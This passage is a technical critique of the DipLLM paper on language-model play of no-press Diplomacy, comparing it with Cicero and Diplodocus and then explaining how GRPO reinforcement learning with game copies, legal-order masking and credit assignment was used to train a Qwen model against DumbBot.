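This differs from the exact calculation, which would weight each example by the target probability, exp(V_d) divided by its sum over all the unit's possible orders. Here the weight is just exp(V_d). The missing divisor is the same for every order in a given position, so omitting it doesn't change which orders the model should prefer there, but it does change how much each position counts. With anchor probabilities equal, an example with an expected score of 0.6 gets 1.65 times the weight of one with a score of 0.1, so the model learns more from positions where its side is doing well. A model with unlimited capacity could fit every position despite the unequal weights, but a real model has to use the same parameters for all of them.

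The larger problem is the last step of the derivation, where Xu and colleagues replace a sum over all possible orders with an average over the orders in the data. This replacement is correct only if every order appears equally often. If good orders appear more often because they came from the target policy, weighting them by their value counts the same preference twice.

### Which orders were in the data?

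Xu and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of how they chose the training actions. In the main text, they say they sampled complete actions from the target policy. In the appendix, they describe the correct answer for each position as the action that the search found had the highest joint score.

The difference matters because, under the shortcut, every order in an action gets the same weight, exp(f). A model that fits the data perfectly therefore chooses each action in proportion to its frequency in the data times exp(f). In the example with two armies, this gives:

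| Actions in the training data | What the model learns | Supported attack |
|---|---|---|
| Every action equally often | exp(f), the intended target | 39% |
| Sampled from the target policy | exp(2f) | 53% |
| Only the highest-scoring action | Always that action | 100% |

If the main text is right, the learned policy is sharper than the target, meaning it puts more probability on the best actions. If the appendix is right, the target is no longer a mixed policy, and the weights only determine how much each position counts. Either way, the model is easier to predict, although a sharper policy can also score better against opponents who don't exploit that predictability.

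On a more charitable reading, the search used the original formula, with the division, and Xu and colleagues sampled from its output. Actions would then appear in proportion to about exp(10f), and the weights would change this to exp(11f). The double counting would still be an error, but it would be harmless, since the probability of the supported attack in the example would rise only from 98.7% to 99.2%.

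The weights probably had little effect. If Q is a sum-of-squares score between 0 and 1, an action that scores five percentage points higher than another gets only about 5% more weight. The anchor can matter more, since an action to which DipNet gives 50 times the probability of another gets 48% more weight. If so, DipLLM learned from the search mainly through which actions were in the data, and the method is close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a better player's moves.

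Xu and colleagues checked the result on the opening turn. The search mostly chose between two actions, one sending the army in Munich to Silesia and the other to the Ruhr. (Xu and colleagues describe this as England's opening, but the army in Munich belongs to Germany.) The model gave both actions a low probability before fine-tuning and a much higher one afterward, which suggests that it learned a mixture rather than a single best action. The evidence is weak, though, because the search involves chance and could have favored different actions in different games. The opening is also the easiest position to learn, since it occurs in every game.

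DipLLM may fall short of what search can do. Jacob and colleagues ran piKL-Hedge with the same numbers of rounds and candidates, and it scored 60.1% against six copies of DipNet, while DipLLM scored 29.4%. The comparison isn't exact, because their search had better networks and a much weaker pull toward human play (λ = 0.001).

### What the second theorem covers

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The second theorem in *DipLLM* is about two-player zero-sum games, such as chess and Go. If both players keep updating their policies by the exact unit-level formula, their average policies approach a Nash equilibrium to within the larger of the two players' values of

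β × δ, where δ is the largest value of log(1/τ(a)) over the player's actions

This is the most either player could gain by switching to another policy. Xu and colleagues get the result by combining their first theorem with a proof by Jacob and colleagues.

Even for two players, the guarantee is weak at the settings used. Among 50 candidates, at least one must have an anchor probability of 2% or less, so δ is at least log 50, or 3.9. With β at 0.1, the bound is at least 0.39. If scores run from 0 to 1, a player might still gain 39 percentage points by switching. The true figure could be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem also doesn't apply to DipLLM itself, which is a network trained on approximate values, not a player that keeps updating its policy by the formula.

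The theorem gives no guarantee for seven players. Suppose England and France can each take Belgium with the other's support. Either supported attack is an equilibrium if neither country gains by changing its order alone. But if a program has learned to support and its human neighbor also expects to support, nobody attacks. This mismatch can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because a player's strategy from one equilibrium works equally well against the opponent's strategy from any other.

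With more than two players, Hedge is only guaranteed to reach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no player would do better by committing to one fixed action in advance. Such a pattern can depend on players coordinating their actions. For example, England might attack with France's support half the time, and France might attack with England's support the other half. But DipLLM chooses orders for only one player. If England and France each decide independently, with equal probability, whether to attack or support, then half the time they will both attack or both support.

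An equilibrium also protects a player against opponents only if they change their policies one at a time. In Diplomacy, two neighbors can change their policies together and attack a third player.

Xu and colleagues cite earlier work on Diplomacy to support their claim that results from two-player games can carry over to games with more players. But one of the papers they cite, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argues the opposite for games that involve cooperation, and its method instead penalizes departures from human play. DipLLM's training target also includes such a penalty, through DipNet. This is a practical reason to expect DipLLM's method to work with seven players, but only results from games can show whether it does.

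## Does DipLLM play better than Cicero?

Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM surpasses Cicero with 1.5% as much training data. DipLLM did slightly better in their main test, but the games had no messages or human players, and Cicero played without its search.

### The main test

Xu and colleagues tested five programs: DipLLM, Cicero, DipNet, and two from *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, DORA and DNVI. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA purely by self-play, while DNVI learned to imitate human games before self-play. For the test, Xu and colleagues drew programs at random and had them play 1v6 games.

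| Program | SoS score | Wins | Survives without winning | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% | 50.3% | 27.4% |
| Cicero | 20.8% | 20.5% | 50.1% | 29.4% |
| DNVI | 6.6% | 4.3% | 35.8% | 59.9% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% | 33.0% | 62.3% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% | 30.1% | 68.8% |

DipLLM leads Cicero by 2.2 points in score and 1.8 points in wins. These are averages over several opponents, three of them weak, so some of the lead may come from beating the weak opponents by more than Cicero does.

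It is hard to tell how certain the lead is, because the standard errors that Xu and colleagues report are inconsistent. DipLLM's survival rate has an error of 0.7 points, about what one would expect from 5,000 games. Its elimination rate, from the same games, has an error of 0.1 points, which would take about 200,000 games. Perhaps Xu and colleagues calculated the errors from a few batches of games, which gives unreliable estimates. The errors they give for both programs' scores and wins are 0.1 to 0.3 points, which would put the lead beyond doubt if they were correct. With 5,000 games per program, the lead in wins would be slightly more than two standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that DipLLM was better in this test, but only by a little.

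### How much of Cicero took part?

Every program in the main test gave its orders without searching first. Xu and colleagues did this to save time, and they argue that it is fair because anyone could add a search to any of the programs. That makes sense as a comparison of networks. But Cicero's designers built it to search before every move, and a game without messages doesn't use its message writer or filters either. The test presumably used only the Cicero network that suggests plausible actions to the search, while DipLLM was trained to reproduce what a search had chosen.

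The lack of messages matters because Cicero's main achievement was to negotiate with people. Xu and colleagues mention in their introduction, but not in their abstract, that the games were no-press. In their summary for general readers, on the website of the July 2025 conference where they presented the work, they describe Diplomacy as a game of negotiation and then say that DipLLM performs better than the top systems, so a reader could easily conclude that DipLLM negotiates.

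Results without messages may not carry over to the full game. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets general language models play Diplomacy without extra training. They scored each model by how long it survived and how many centers it held, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 beat Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages. With messages, the difference was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance.

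Diplodocus would be a better benchmark than Cicero for the no-press game. The program, presented in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, learned by self-play with a penalty for departing from human-like play, and it searches before each move. Its designers arranged 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which.

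One version of Diplodocus averaged 27% over 50 games and ranked first among the 43 players with at least five games. Another averaged 26% and ranked third. The standard errors were 4 points, so the best human players may have been just as good. DORA, which scored far below DipLLM in the test by Xu and colleagues, averaged 13% against people and ranked 32nd, even with its search switched on.

Xu and colleagues cite this work but did not test DipLLM against Diplodocus or against people. DipLLM's 23.0% also isn't directly comparable to Diplodocus's 27% or the 25.8% that Cicero scored against people, because scores depend on the opponents.

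### Cicero with its search switched on

In a second test, one DipLLM, still playing without search, faced six copies of Cicero that did search. Xu and colleagues varied how many rounds of search Cicero got and report that DipLLM's win rate stayed above 14.3%, or one in seven, throughout. This is stronger evidence than the main test because Cicero used search. The 14.3% threshold is also slightly higher than an equally good player's expected win rate, since some games have no winner.

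However, Xu and colleagues don't report the reverse test, with one searching Cicero against six DipLLMs, which could come out differently.

Xu and colleagues also describe one game in detail. In spring 1909, DipLLM was playing England and was in a standoff with France, played by Cicero. England's armies in Burgundy and Picardy kept the French units in Brest and Gascony busy while its fleets attacked the weakly defended Mid-Atlantic Ocean. By fall 1910 England had taken Spain, and a few turns later it held all of France. Xu and colleagues call this a feint and an effective use of deception. It was good play, but DipLLM outputs only orders, so we can't tell whether it planned a feint or attacked on two fronts and happened to succeed. They chose this game as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often DipLLM plays like this.

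DipLLM needed 10–20% of Cicero's computing time per turn. Cicero must have been using search in this comparison, because a network that chooses moves without search is usually fast, whereas DipLLM has to run an eight-billion-parameter model once for every unit. The shorter computing time may matter more than two points of score to anyone who wants to run many games.

### An inconsistent table

During peer review, Xu and colleagues also tried adding a small search to DipLLM itself. The appendix gives these results, where a rollout is one simulated continuation of the game:

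| Rollouts | SoS score | Wins | Survives without winning | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 13.1% | 47.1% | 38.3% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 14.7% | 47.8% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 20.2% | 15.6% | 47.4% | 37.0% |

The opponent is Cicero in the caption but DipNet in the text above it. Neither fits the rest of the paper. If it was DipNet, the first row should match the earlier result for DipLLM without search (a score of 29.4% and 25.2% wins). If it was Cicero, DipLLM won less than an equal share of the games (14.3%), although Xu and colleagues say it stayed above that even when Cicero used search.

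The caption is probably right, because the conflict is then about one percentage point instead of twelve. The scores also fit. If the main test weighted DipLLM's four opponents equally, and DipLLM scored 29.4% against DipNet and 16.7% against Cicero, it must have averaged 23% against DORA and DNVI to reach 23.0% overall. An average between the other two scores is expected, since DORA and DNVI did better than DipNet in the main test and worse than Cicero.

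A typing error may also explain the contradiction. Wins, survivals and eliminations add up to 100% in the second and third rows but only 98.5% in the first. If the missing 1.5 points belong to the wins, DipLLM won 14.6% of the games, and there is no contradiction.

On this reading, DipLLM scores 16.7% against six copies of Cicero, compared with the 14.3% a seventh copy would score. That would make it a slightly better no-press player than Cicero without search. The result is more impressive if Cicero was searching in these games, but the table doesn't give its settings.

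The table also shows that ten rollouts raised DipLLM's score by 3.5 points. Its training was supposed to make search during the game unnecessary, but evidently it only partly succeeded.

### What the 1.5% leaves out

The papers on Cicero, DORA and DNVI don't report exactly how much data the programs used. In a footnote, Xu and colleagues say they estimated it from the number of graphics processors (GPUs). By their account, Cicero's training used up to 448 GPUs to generate games. Bakhtin and colleagues used 192 GPUs, spread over 24 machines, for the main DORA run.

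This is a rough way to estimate the amount of data, because the number of games a GPU can produce depends on the size of the network and on how long the program searches before each move. A program that searches ten times as long needs roughly ten times the computing power for the same number of games.

The 1.5% estimate is also hard to reconcile with other figures. If the 500 games in DipLLM's largest training set are 1.5% of Cicero's data, Cicero used about 33,000 games. But Cicero's message writer alone was trained on 40,408 human games, and its value network also needed self-play games. So the estimate must leave out the human games or count something other than games.

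It also leaves out most of what DipLLM inherited:

- **DipNet.** The program that played the training games and served as the anchor had itself learned from a collection of more than 150,000 human games.
- **The value network.** Jacob and colleagues used one trained on human games in their original search, but Xu and colleagues used one from reinforcement learning.
- **The search.** At up to 89,600 estimates per turn, 500 games with 20 movement turns each would take up to 900 million estimates.
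- **Llama 3 8B.** DipLLM started from a model that had already learned from a huge amount of general text. Cicero's message writer also started from a pretrained model, but a smaller one.

So the 1.5% is best read as the extra data needed by someone who already has DipNet, a value network and a general language model. Researchers can get all three, so they can still build DipLLM with little extra data. But the 1.5% doesn't show that a language model can learn Diplomacy from that fraction of the experience Cicero needed.

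### Training or interface?

Besides its training, DipLLM has an interface that lets it choose orders for one unit at a time. Here are the full results of the test that separated the two, against six copies of DipNet:

| Chooses one unit at a time | Fine-tuned | SoS score | Wins | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 0.8% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| Yes | No | 9.9% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
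| Yes | Yes | 29.4% | 25.2% | 29.0% |

Fine-tuning adds 0.6 points when the model names all its orders at once and 19.5 points when it chooses them one at a time. The one-at-a-time interface adds 9.7 points without fine-tuning and 28.6 with it. DipLLM's strength depends on both, since fine-tuning adds little without the interface and the interface alone leaves the model below an equal share.

Some of the 9.9% may be due to DipNet, which probably produced the short lists of candidate orders in the prompts. The search settings allow at most six candidates per unit, the same number as in the published prompt, which supports this. A program that picked at random from these lists would be a useful comparison, but Xu and colleagues don't report one.

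The choice of opponent also favors DipLLM. DipNet was the anchor for all seven players in the search that produced the training data, so the search looked for good replies to opponents who play somewhat like DipNet. DipLLM then faced six copies of DipNet. It would probably do worse against equally strong opponents with a different style.

### The same games for DipNet

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned DipNet on the games they had collected, and tested it and DipLLM against six copies of the original DipNet. With little data, the fine-tuned DipNet did better, as expected of a network already trained on the game. DipLLM overtook it with 100 games and was 6.7 points ahead with 500.

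This is the best evidence that the language model contributes something. But DipNet also improved a lot when fine-tuned. If the 6.7 points are on the same scale as DipLLM's score of 29.4%, the fine-tuned DipNet reached 22.7% with the same 500 games. The original DipNet would score 14.3% against copies of itself. Measured from that level, DipNet's gain would be more than half of DipLLM's, with about 0.3 billion parameters instead of eight billion.

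The two models also learned in different ways. DipLLM learned from the values found by the search, using its special loss function. Xu and colleagues say they trained DipNet on the "raw data", following the method of Bakhtin and colleagues, but it isn't clear whether this included the search results. If it didn't, DipNet learned mostly from its own moves, and the comparison unfairly favours DipLLM.

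### Two other ways to train the model

The appendix compares DipLLM's training method with two common alternatives, again against six copies of DipNet.

*Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each reward with an estimate of the expected reward. Training makes an action more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. PPO also stops rewarding changes to an action's probability beyond a set limit in each update, often about 20%. Without this limit, a few lucky games could change the policy so much that it stops working.

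*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with a fixed copy of the original model. The method is popular for training chatbots because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to score each one. Xu and colleagues created the pairs from game results, marking the orders that led to higher rewards as better.

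| Training method | SoS score | Wins | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM's method | 29.4% | 25.2% | 29.0% |
| PPO | 23.4% | 20.2% | 34.4% |
| DPO | 1.2% | 0.7% | 61.1% |

DPO did extremely badly. When the model chose orders one unit at a time, as DipLLM does, DPO made it much worse than the untrained model, which scored 9.9%. Xu and colleagues blame unclear preferences. For example, France might make a well-supported attack on Burgundy but lose the game five years later because Russia collapsed and Turkey took over the east. A label based on the result would mark the attack as the worse choice, even though it was sound. DPO also uses only which answer was better, so a tiny difference in reward counts as much as a huge one.

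PPO did much better. If it started from the same untrained model, it improved about two thirds as much as DipLLM's method, apparently without needing a search to label the moves. Xu and colleagues conclude that their method is better, but they don't say how many games or how much computing time PPO had. Reinforcement learning often keeps improving with more games, so the six-point gap could come from a difference in the amount of training.

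Earlier results with DipNet give some reason to think that plain reinforcement learning is hard in Diplomacy. Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet further by self-play for about 20,000 updates, rewarding it for each center gained as well as for the final result. The new version won 14.0% of games against six copies of the original, and the original won 6.2% against six copies of the new version, but their overall ratings did not differ significantly.

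### DipLLM against general models

Xu and colleagues also had DipLLM play against three general language models that had no Diplomacy training. DipLLM scored 60.7% and won 69.7% of its games. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 16.3%, DeepSeek-R1 14.6% and GPT-4o 3.7%.

The lead is probably large enough to hold up despite some doubts about the numbers. In this table, DipLLM held the most centers in 68.2% of games, which is less than its win rate. That is impossible if wins count, because a winner always has the most centers. Xu and colleagues define the category as covering only games without a winner, but then the two figures should add up to at most 100%, and they add up to more. It is also unclear whether the general models received the same lists of candidates and chose for one unit at a time. This matters because such help improved untrained Llama so much.

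All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models have long surpassed them. No one seems to have published a later test of DipLLM, so it is unknown whether it would still beat the best general models. Duffy and colleagues cite DipLLM as earlier work, but they tested only models without Diplomacy training. In their games, larger models generally did better, with o3 and Kimi-K2 at the top.

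### What better prompts can do

Duffy and colleagues also improved the play of small models without changing their weights. Their software lists all legal orders and adds facts about each unit, such as the nearest enemy units and the shortest path to the nearest supply centers. Even so, Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. Holding is sometimes right, but a player who holds this often will rarely gain centers.

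They wrote three new sets of instructions, each more aggressive than the last:

1. The first set told the model which orders to prefer, beginning with support for its own attacks. Holds fell to 45.8%.
2. The second told it that nearly every hold wastes a turn and that even failed attacks force enemies to defend. Holds fell to 40.8%.
3. The third demanded a list of centers to capture and included the line "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards". Holds fell to 24.1%, and moves rose to 66.1% of orders.

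The lower hold rate may partly reflect fewer formatting mistakes rather than better play, because the software replaces missing or invalid orders with holds. But the share of move orders that succeeded rose with the later prompts, and the results of a small test of whole games also suggest better play. Devstral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, won three of ten games as France with the original prompt and nine of ten with the third. If the two prompts were equally effective, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

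These results aren't directly comparable with DipLLM's because the models were three times as large, could send messages and mostly faced other small models, which are probably easier to beat than DipNet. Still, the results suggest that some of an untrained model's apparent lack of skill is just excessive caution, which a few sentences in the prompt can correct.

Xu and colleagues tested a prompted agent that used techniques from Richelieu, an earlier Diplomacy program, such as setting subgoals and reflecting on past moves. It did poorly, and they left it out of the main test. But they don't say whether it chose orders one unit at a time, and their ablation doesn't include a version of Llama that both chose orders this way and had a carefully improved prompt. Better prompting might therefore have produced some of the 19.5 points that they attribute to fine-tuning.

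## How does reinforcement learning teach a language model to give better orders?

DipLLM needed a search to work out which orders were good, but reinforcement learning can use the results of games instead. Ben Glickenhaus tried this on no-press Diplomacy in the winter of 2025–26. He trained Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with LoRA and measured its play against DumbBot, an old program that follows hand-written rules.

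### Scoring a game against its copies

Whether a final result is good depends on the position it came from. Eight centers is a good result for France from a position with three centers and a bad one from a position with twelve. An RL method therefore needs an estimate of the result to expect from each position. PPO usually gets this estimate from an additional network, which also has to be trained. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, instead uses the average result of several attempts from the same position.

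In Glickenhaus's project it works like this:

1. The software copies a game at one position, which gives a group of identical games.
2. The model plays every copy to the end. It draws its orders at random from its policy, so the copies soon diverge.
3. Each copy gets a reward, R.
4. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each copy's reward. The difference is the copy's *advantage*, A.
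5. Training makes the orders in copies with a positive advantage more likely, and those in copies with a negative advantage less likely.

For a group of K copies, the advantage of copy i is

A_i = R_i − (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_K) / K

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this form of the formula for a training run on full-press Diplomacy. The original GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps advantages about the same size across groups.

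Suppose the model plays France and the software makes four copies of a position in spring 1903. The final rewards are 0.42, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.08, with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.135.

| Copy | Final reward | Advantage | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | +0.22 | +1.63 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.74 |
| 4 | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.89 |

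Training now makes France's orders in copy 1 more likely, leaves those in copy 2 alone, and makes those in copies 3 and 4 less likely. If France attacked Burgundy in copy 1 and held in the other three, attacking becomes more likely the next time this position comes up. The model's orders in similar positions change too, since it uses the same parameters for all of them.

GRPO limits the size of each change in the same way as PPO. Let ρ be the probability that the model now gives to a piece of text, divided by the probability it gave when it played the game. Training maximizes the average, over all pieces of text in all copies, of

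min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits and ε is often 0.2. If the model attacked Burgundy with a probability of 30%, the formula gives no further credit for raising that above 36% in this update. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the one that training started from.

### Why the copies must start from the same position

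The group's average is a fair standard only if every game in the group had the same prospects at the start. Suppose a group mixes two games from a strong French position with two from a weak one:

| Starting position | Final reward | Advantage in the mixed group | Advantage among games from the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.50 | +0.245 | +0.05 |
| Strong | 0.40 | +0.145 | −0.05 |
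| Weak | 0.10 | −0.155 | +0.04 |
| Weak | 0.02 | −0.235 | −0.04 |

In the mixed group, training would reinforce the worse of the two strong games and discourage the better of the two weak ones, because the advantages would mostly reflect each game's starting position. Such errors average out over enough games, but a few dozen updates may not include enough.

Even the opening position differs between powers. In the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected, Turkey won 7.2% of the time and was eliminated 26.0% of the time, while Austria won 4.3% of the time and was eliminated 48.1% of the time. Comparing Turkish games with Austrian ones in the same group would partly reward the model for playing Turkey. Training language models on two-player games raises a similar problem when one side has an advantage. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes a version of GRPO for self-play that calculates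 the averages separately for each role.

Diplomacy suits this kind of copying because it has no dice or hidden cards, so a program can restore a position exactly and compute the result of any set of orders. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, replayed 33,279 human no-press games through a rules engine, which reproduced 99.7% of them exactly.

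A language model can't yet replace the game engine. Ni and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol the board and everyone's orders for a movement turn and asked it for the resulting board. It got the whole board right 10.1% of the time. They also fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 Diplomacy examples, half with everyone's orders and half with only one player's, and it got the whole board right 30.8% of the time.

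### One score for a hundred orders

A player with five units gives about 100 orders in 20 movement turns. The simplest form of GRPO assigns the same advantage to all of them, so training on a game that went well makes its blunders more likely as well as its good orders. The *credit assignment problem* is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit for a result.

The other players add to the problem, because their orders determine much of what happens to France. When Ni and colleagues showed their fine-tuned Qwen3-8B only one player's orders, it correctly predicted the board after a movement turn 1.8% of the time, compared with 30.8% when it saw everyone's orders. Those figures are for a single turn, and a game's final result depends on many turns.

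Game scores are a noisy measure of how good an order is. The standard error of SearchBot's average score against people implies a standard deviation of about 34 points between games. If scores from copies of one position vary only half as much, and attacking Burgundy is worth two points more than holding, it would take roughly 580 copies with each order for the difference to reach two standard errors. A single group therefore gives almost no information about a single order. GRPO can still work because the errors partly cancel when similar orders appear in many groups, but this takes a lot of games.

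Rewards during the game give faster feedback. In Glickenhaus's project, about 90% of the reward came from the final outcome and the rest from individual turns. Paquette and colleagues relied more on the short term when they trained DipNet by reinforcement learning. They averaged two rewards:

- one point for every center gained and minus one for every center lost
- 34 points for an outright win, or, in a draw, 34 points divided among the players in proportion to their centers

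A player who starts with three centers and draws with ten gets 17 points, of which 7 (about 41%) come from the center-by-center reward and 10 from the other reward.

A per-turn reward can encourage short-sighted moves. For example, France might take an undefended center from England in 1902 and gain a point immediately, but lose its only ally. Giving the per-turn reward a small weight limits this risk.

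The per-turn reward helps with credit assignment only if training links it to the turn in which it was earned. Gains and losses of centers over a whole game add up to the final number of centers minus the starting number, which the final outcome already reflects. If every order gets credit for the game's total, the per-turn reward therefore adds hardly any information. *Breaking the Impasse* mentions one method, MARS, that calculates a separate advantage for each turn.

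Glickenhaus also gave individual orders different weights. This is useful because plain GRPO can reinforce orders that had no effect. For example, suppose the army in Marseilles supports an attack from Paris on Burgundy, but the army in Paris goes to Picardy instead, so the support does nothing. If France does well anyway because its fleets take Spain and Portugal, plain GRPO makes the useless support more likely.

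Giving that order little or no weight removes the false credit, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid the mistake, which also wasted the army's turn. A penalty would teach that, but it might be applied to the wrong order. If the model chose Marseilles's order first, the support was reasonable, and the mistake was sending Paris elsewhere afterward.

### Allowing only legal orders

A language model can write orders that the rules forbid. If 95% of a model's orders are legal, a set of ten is entirely legal only 60% of the time. Glickenhaus therefore restricted the output to legal orders.

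The usual way to do this is to have the rules engine list the legal orders and, before each piece of text, set the probability of every continuation that can't lead to one of them to zero. Suppose the model has written that the army in Paris moves, and must now name the destination:

| Destination | Model's probability | After the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Marseilles (not adjacent) | 40% | 0% |
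| Burgundy | 30% | 60% |
| Picardy | 10% | 20% |
| Brest | 5% | 10% |
| Gascony | 5% | 10% |
| Anything else | 10% | 0% |

Every order is then legal, and the model's relative preferences among legal orders stay the same. This also saves time, because the model never has to redo an answer to fix a formatting error, the prompt doesn't need to list the options, and the software can fill in text wherever only one continuation is legal. The time saved matters in reinforcement learning, where the model has to write orders for thousands of turns.

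But the trainer must apply the same restriction as the player. In the example, the model played Burgundy with a probability of 60%. If the trainer leaves out the restriction and calculates 30% for the same order, ρ is 0.5 before any learning, far outside the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

Legal orders, such as the useless support from Marseilles, aren't necessarily good ones. DipNet's orders were similarly restricted, and before any training it matched 6.6% of human orders, not much better than picking one of 26 at random (3.8%).

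The alternative is to let the model learn the rules from its failures. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B in a small two-player board game, where an illegal or unreadable move lost the game. The untrained model forfeited 121 of its 160 games. After GRPO training, it forfeited none of 154, and 77% of its moves in completed games were optimal.

GRPO can teach a model to make legal moves, at least in a simple game. But much of the improvement in results then comes from not forfeiting, which makes it harder to tell how much the strategy improved. If the model is restricted to legal orders from the start, any improvement has to come from choosing better among them.

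### Did the model improve?

Glickenhaus reports that the win rate against DumbBot rose from 72% to 80%, each measured over 100 games. The 8-point difference has a standard error of 6 points. If the true win rate had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 18% of the time. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 20. To detect a real 8-point gain reliably, he would have needed about 440 games for each figure.

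Testing several model versions and reporting only the best can also inflate such a result, because luck will usually have helped the version that scored highest. If three equally good versions with a true win rate of 72% each played 100 games, the best result would be about 76% on average.

DumbBot is also a weak baseline. According to Paquette and colleagues, it calculates a value for each province, ranks possible orders by these values, and uses a few rules to coordinate its units. One DumbBot won none of 950 games against six copies of DipNet. In their mixed tournament, it had about the same rating as a program that picks legal orders at random, although six DumbBots were much harder for DipNet to beat than six random players.

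### What counts as a win?

The 80% figure probably doesn't measure the same thing as DipNet's 75% win rate against six DumbBots. Even if it did, the gap would be only 1.2 standard errors, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

For some powers, Glickenhaus reports a 100% win rate with an average of fewer than 8 centers. An outright win takes 18, so these can't have been outright wins. Perhaps a win meant having more centers than anyone else when the game stopped. If the centers are split 7, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4, the leader has a sum-of-squares score of only 28.5%.

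Paquette and colleagues counted the two outcomes separately:

| DipNet against six DumbBots | Share of 950 games |
|---|---|
| Won outright | 74.8% |
| Had the most centers, without winning | 9.2% |
| Survived | 15.4% |
| Eliminated | 0.6% |

If leading counts as winning, DipNet's win rate is 84.0%, higher than Glickenhaus's 80%. But that comparison isn't fair either if his games were shorter, because a lead after a few years isn't equivalent to a lead at the end of a full game. So the results don't show which program is stronger. A match between the two, or average sum-of-squares scores from games of equal length, would be much more informative.

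The 100% figures are also less certain than they look. If the 100 games were split evenly among the seven powers, each power had about 14 games. A player with a true win rate of 81% would win all 14 about 5% of the time.

### The collapse after step 30

Performance rose at first, then collapsed after about 30 training steps. GRPO has several known weaknesses that can cause this, and some of them get worse as the model improves.

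One problem is that groups stop being informative. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the model wins 80% of its games. Then 41% of groups of four have four identical results, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A reward that also reflects the number of centers avoids exact ties, but dividing by the standard deviation then exaggerates small differences. If four copies end with rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last gets an advantage of +1.73, more than the +1.63 that copy 1 got in the earlier example for finishing far ahead of the others. Training then makes large updates based on differences that are mostly luck.

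Training can also make the model's orders less varied. As it reinforces the same orders again and again, their probabilities approach 100%, the copies of a game become nearly identical, and the model stops producing the alternatives that could correct a mistake. A KL penalty or a lower learning rate slows this down, but with a lower learning rate, training needs more games.

A mismatch between the program that plays and the program that trains can also harm learning, because each update then starts from slightly wrong probabilities. The errors may be harmless for a while and build up later.

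Because a falling win rate looks the same in all these cases, telling them apart would require tracking how varied the model's orders are, how many groups have tied results, and how far ρ is from 1 before each update.

Thirty steps is a very short run for reinforcement learning. DipNet's run had about 20,000 updates, although each used much less data, and the experiments in *Breaking the Impasse* had 400. But short runs are not unusual for language models in Diplomacy, where every step requires many long games. Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL*, a LoRA for the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, was trained with GRPO on the full-press game in a run that ended at step 25.

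### Learning from search or from results

DipLLM and Glickenhaus's model both start from a general language model, use LoRA, and play without search after training. They differ in what is used to judge orders.

| | DipLLM | GRPO on game results |
|---|---|---|
| What training learns from | Values that a search computed for candidate actions | Final results, compared within a group |
| What it needs | DipNet, a value network and a search | A rules engine, opponents and a reward |
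| Main cost | The search, once, before training | New games at every step |
| Can it reuse old games? | Yes, five times over | Only briefly |
| What limits it | The quality of the search and of DipNet's candidates | The opponents, and what the model happens to try |

The search gives much more detailed feedback than the final results of games. The Good Start Labs run had 3,184 final results to learn from, one per game. DipLLM's 500 games would contain 70,000 sets of orders if each game lasted 20 movement turns and Xu and colleagues used all seven players. The search could estimate values for up to 50 alternatives to each set. Those estimates contain errors, but each one applies to a specific decision.

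The search also considers orders that the language model hardly ever produces. If the model gives the best orders in a position a probability of one in a thousand, a group of 16 copies includes them only 1.6% of the time at the start of training, and GRPO can't reinforce orders that never occur. It is therefore important to start with a model that already plays reasonable moves, so that reinforcement learning can select among them.

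GRPO doesn't need a value network, so a value network's mistakes can't affect its training. If DipLLM's value network overrates a position, DipLLM learns to seek it, while a model trained on game results eventually loses enough games from that position to stop seeking it. In principle, such a model can keep improving as long as its opponents are challenging.

Most of the computing time in training goes into playing games. GRPO compares the model's current probabilities with those it had during the game, so old games soon stop being useful and the model has to play new ones. Good Start Labs' run took 95 hours, and the training in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* cost about $30,000. Both were full-press runs, in which the model also writes messages. A no-press run with a 14-billion-parameter model should be much cheaper, since orders are short.

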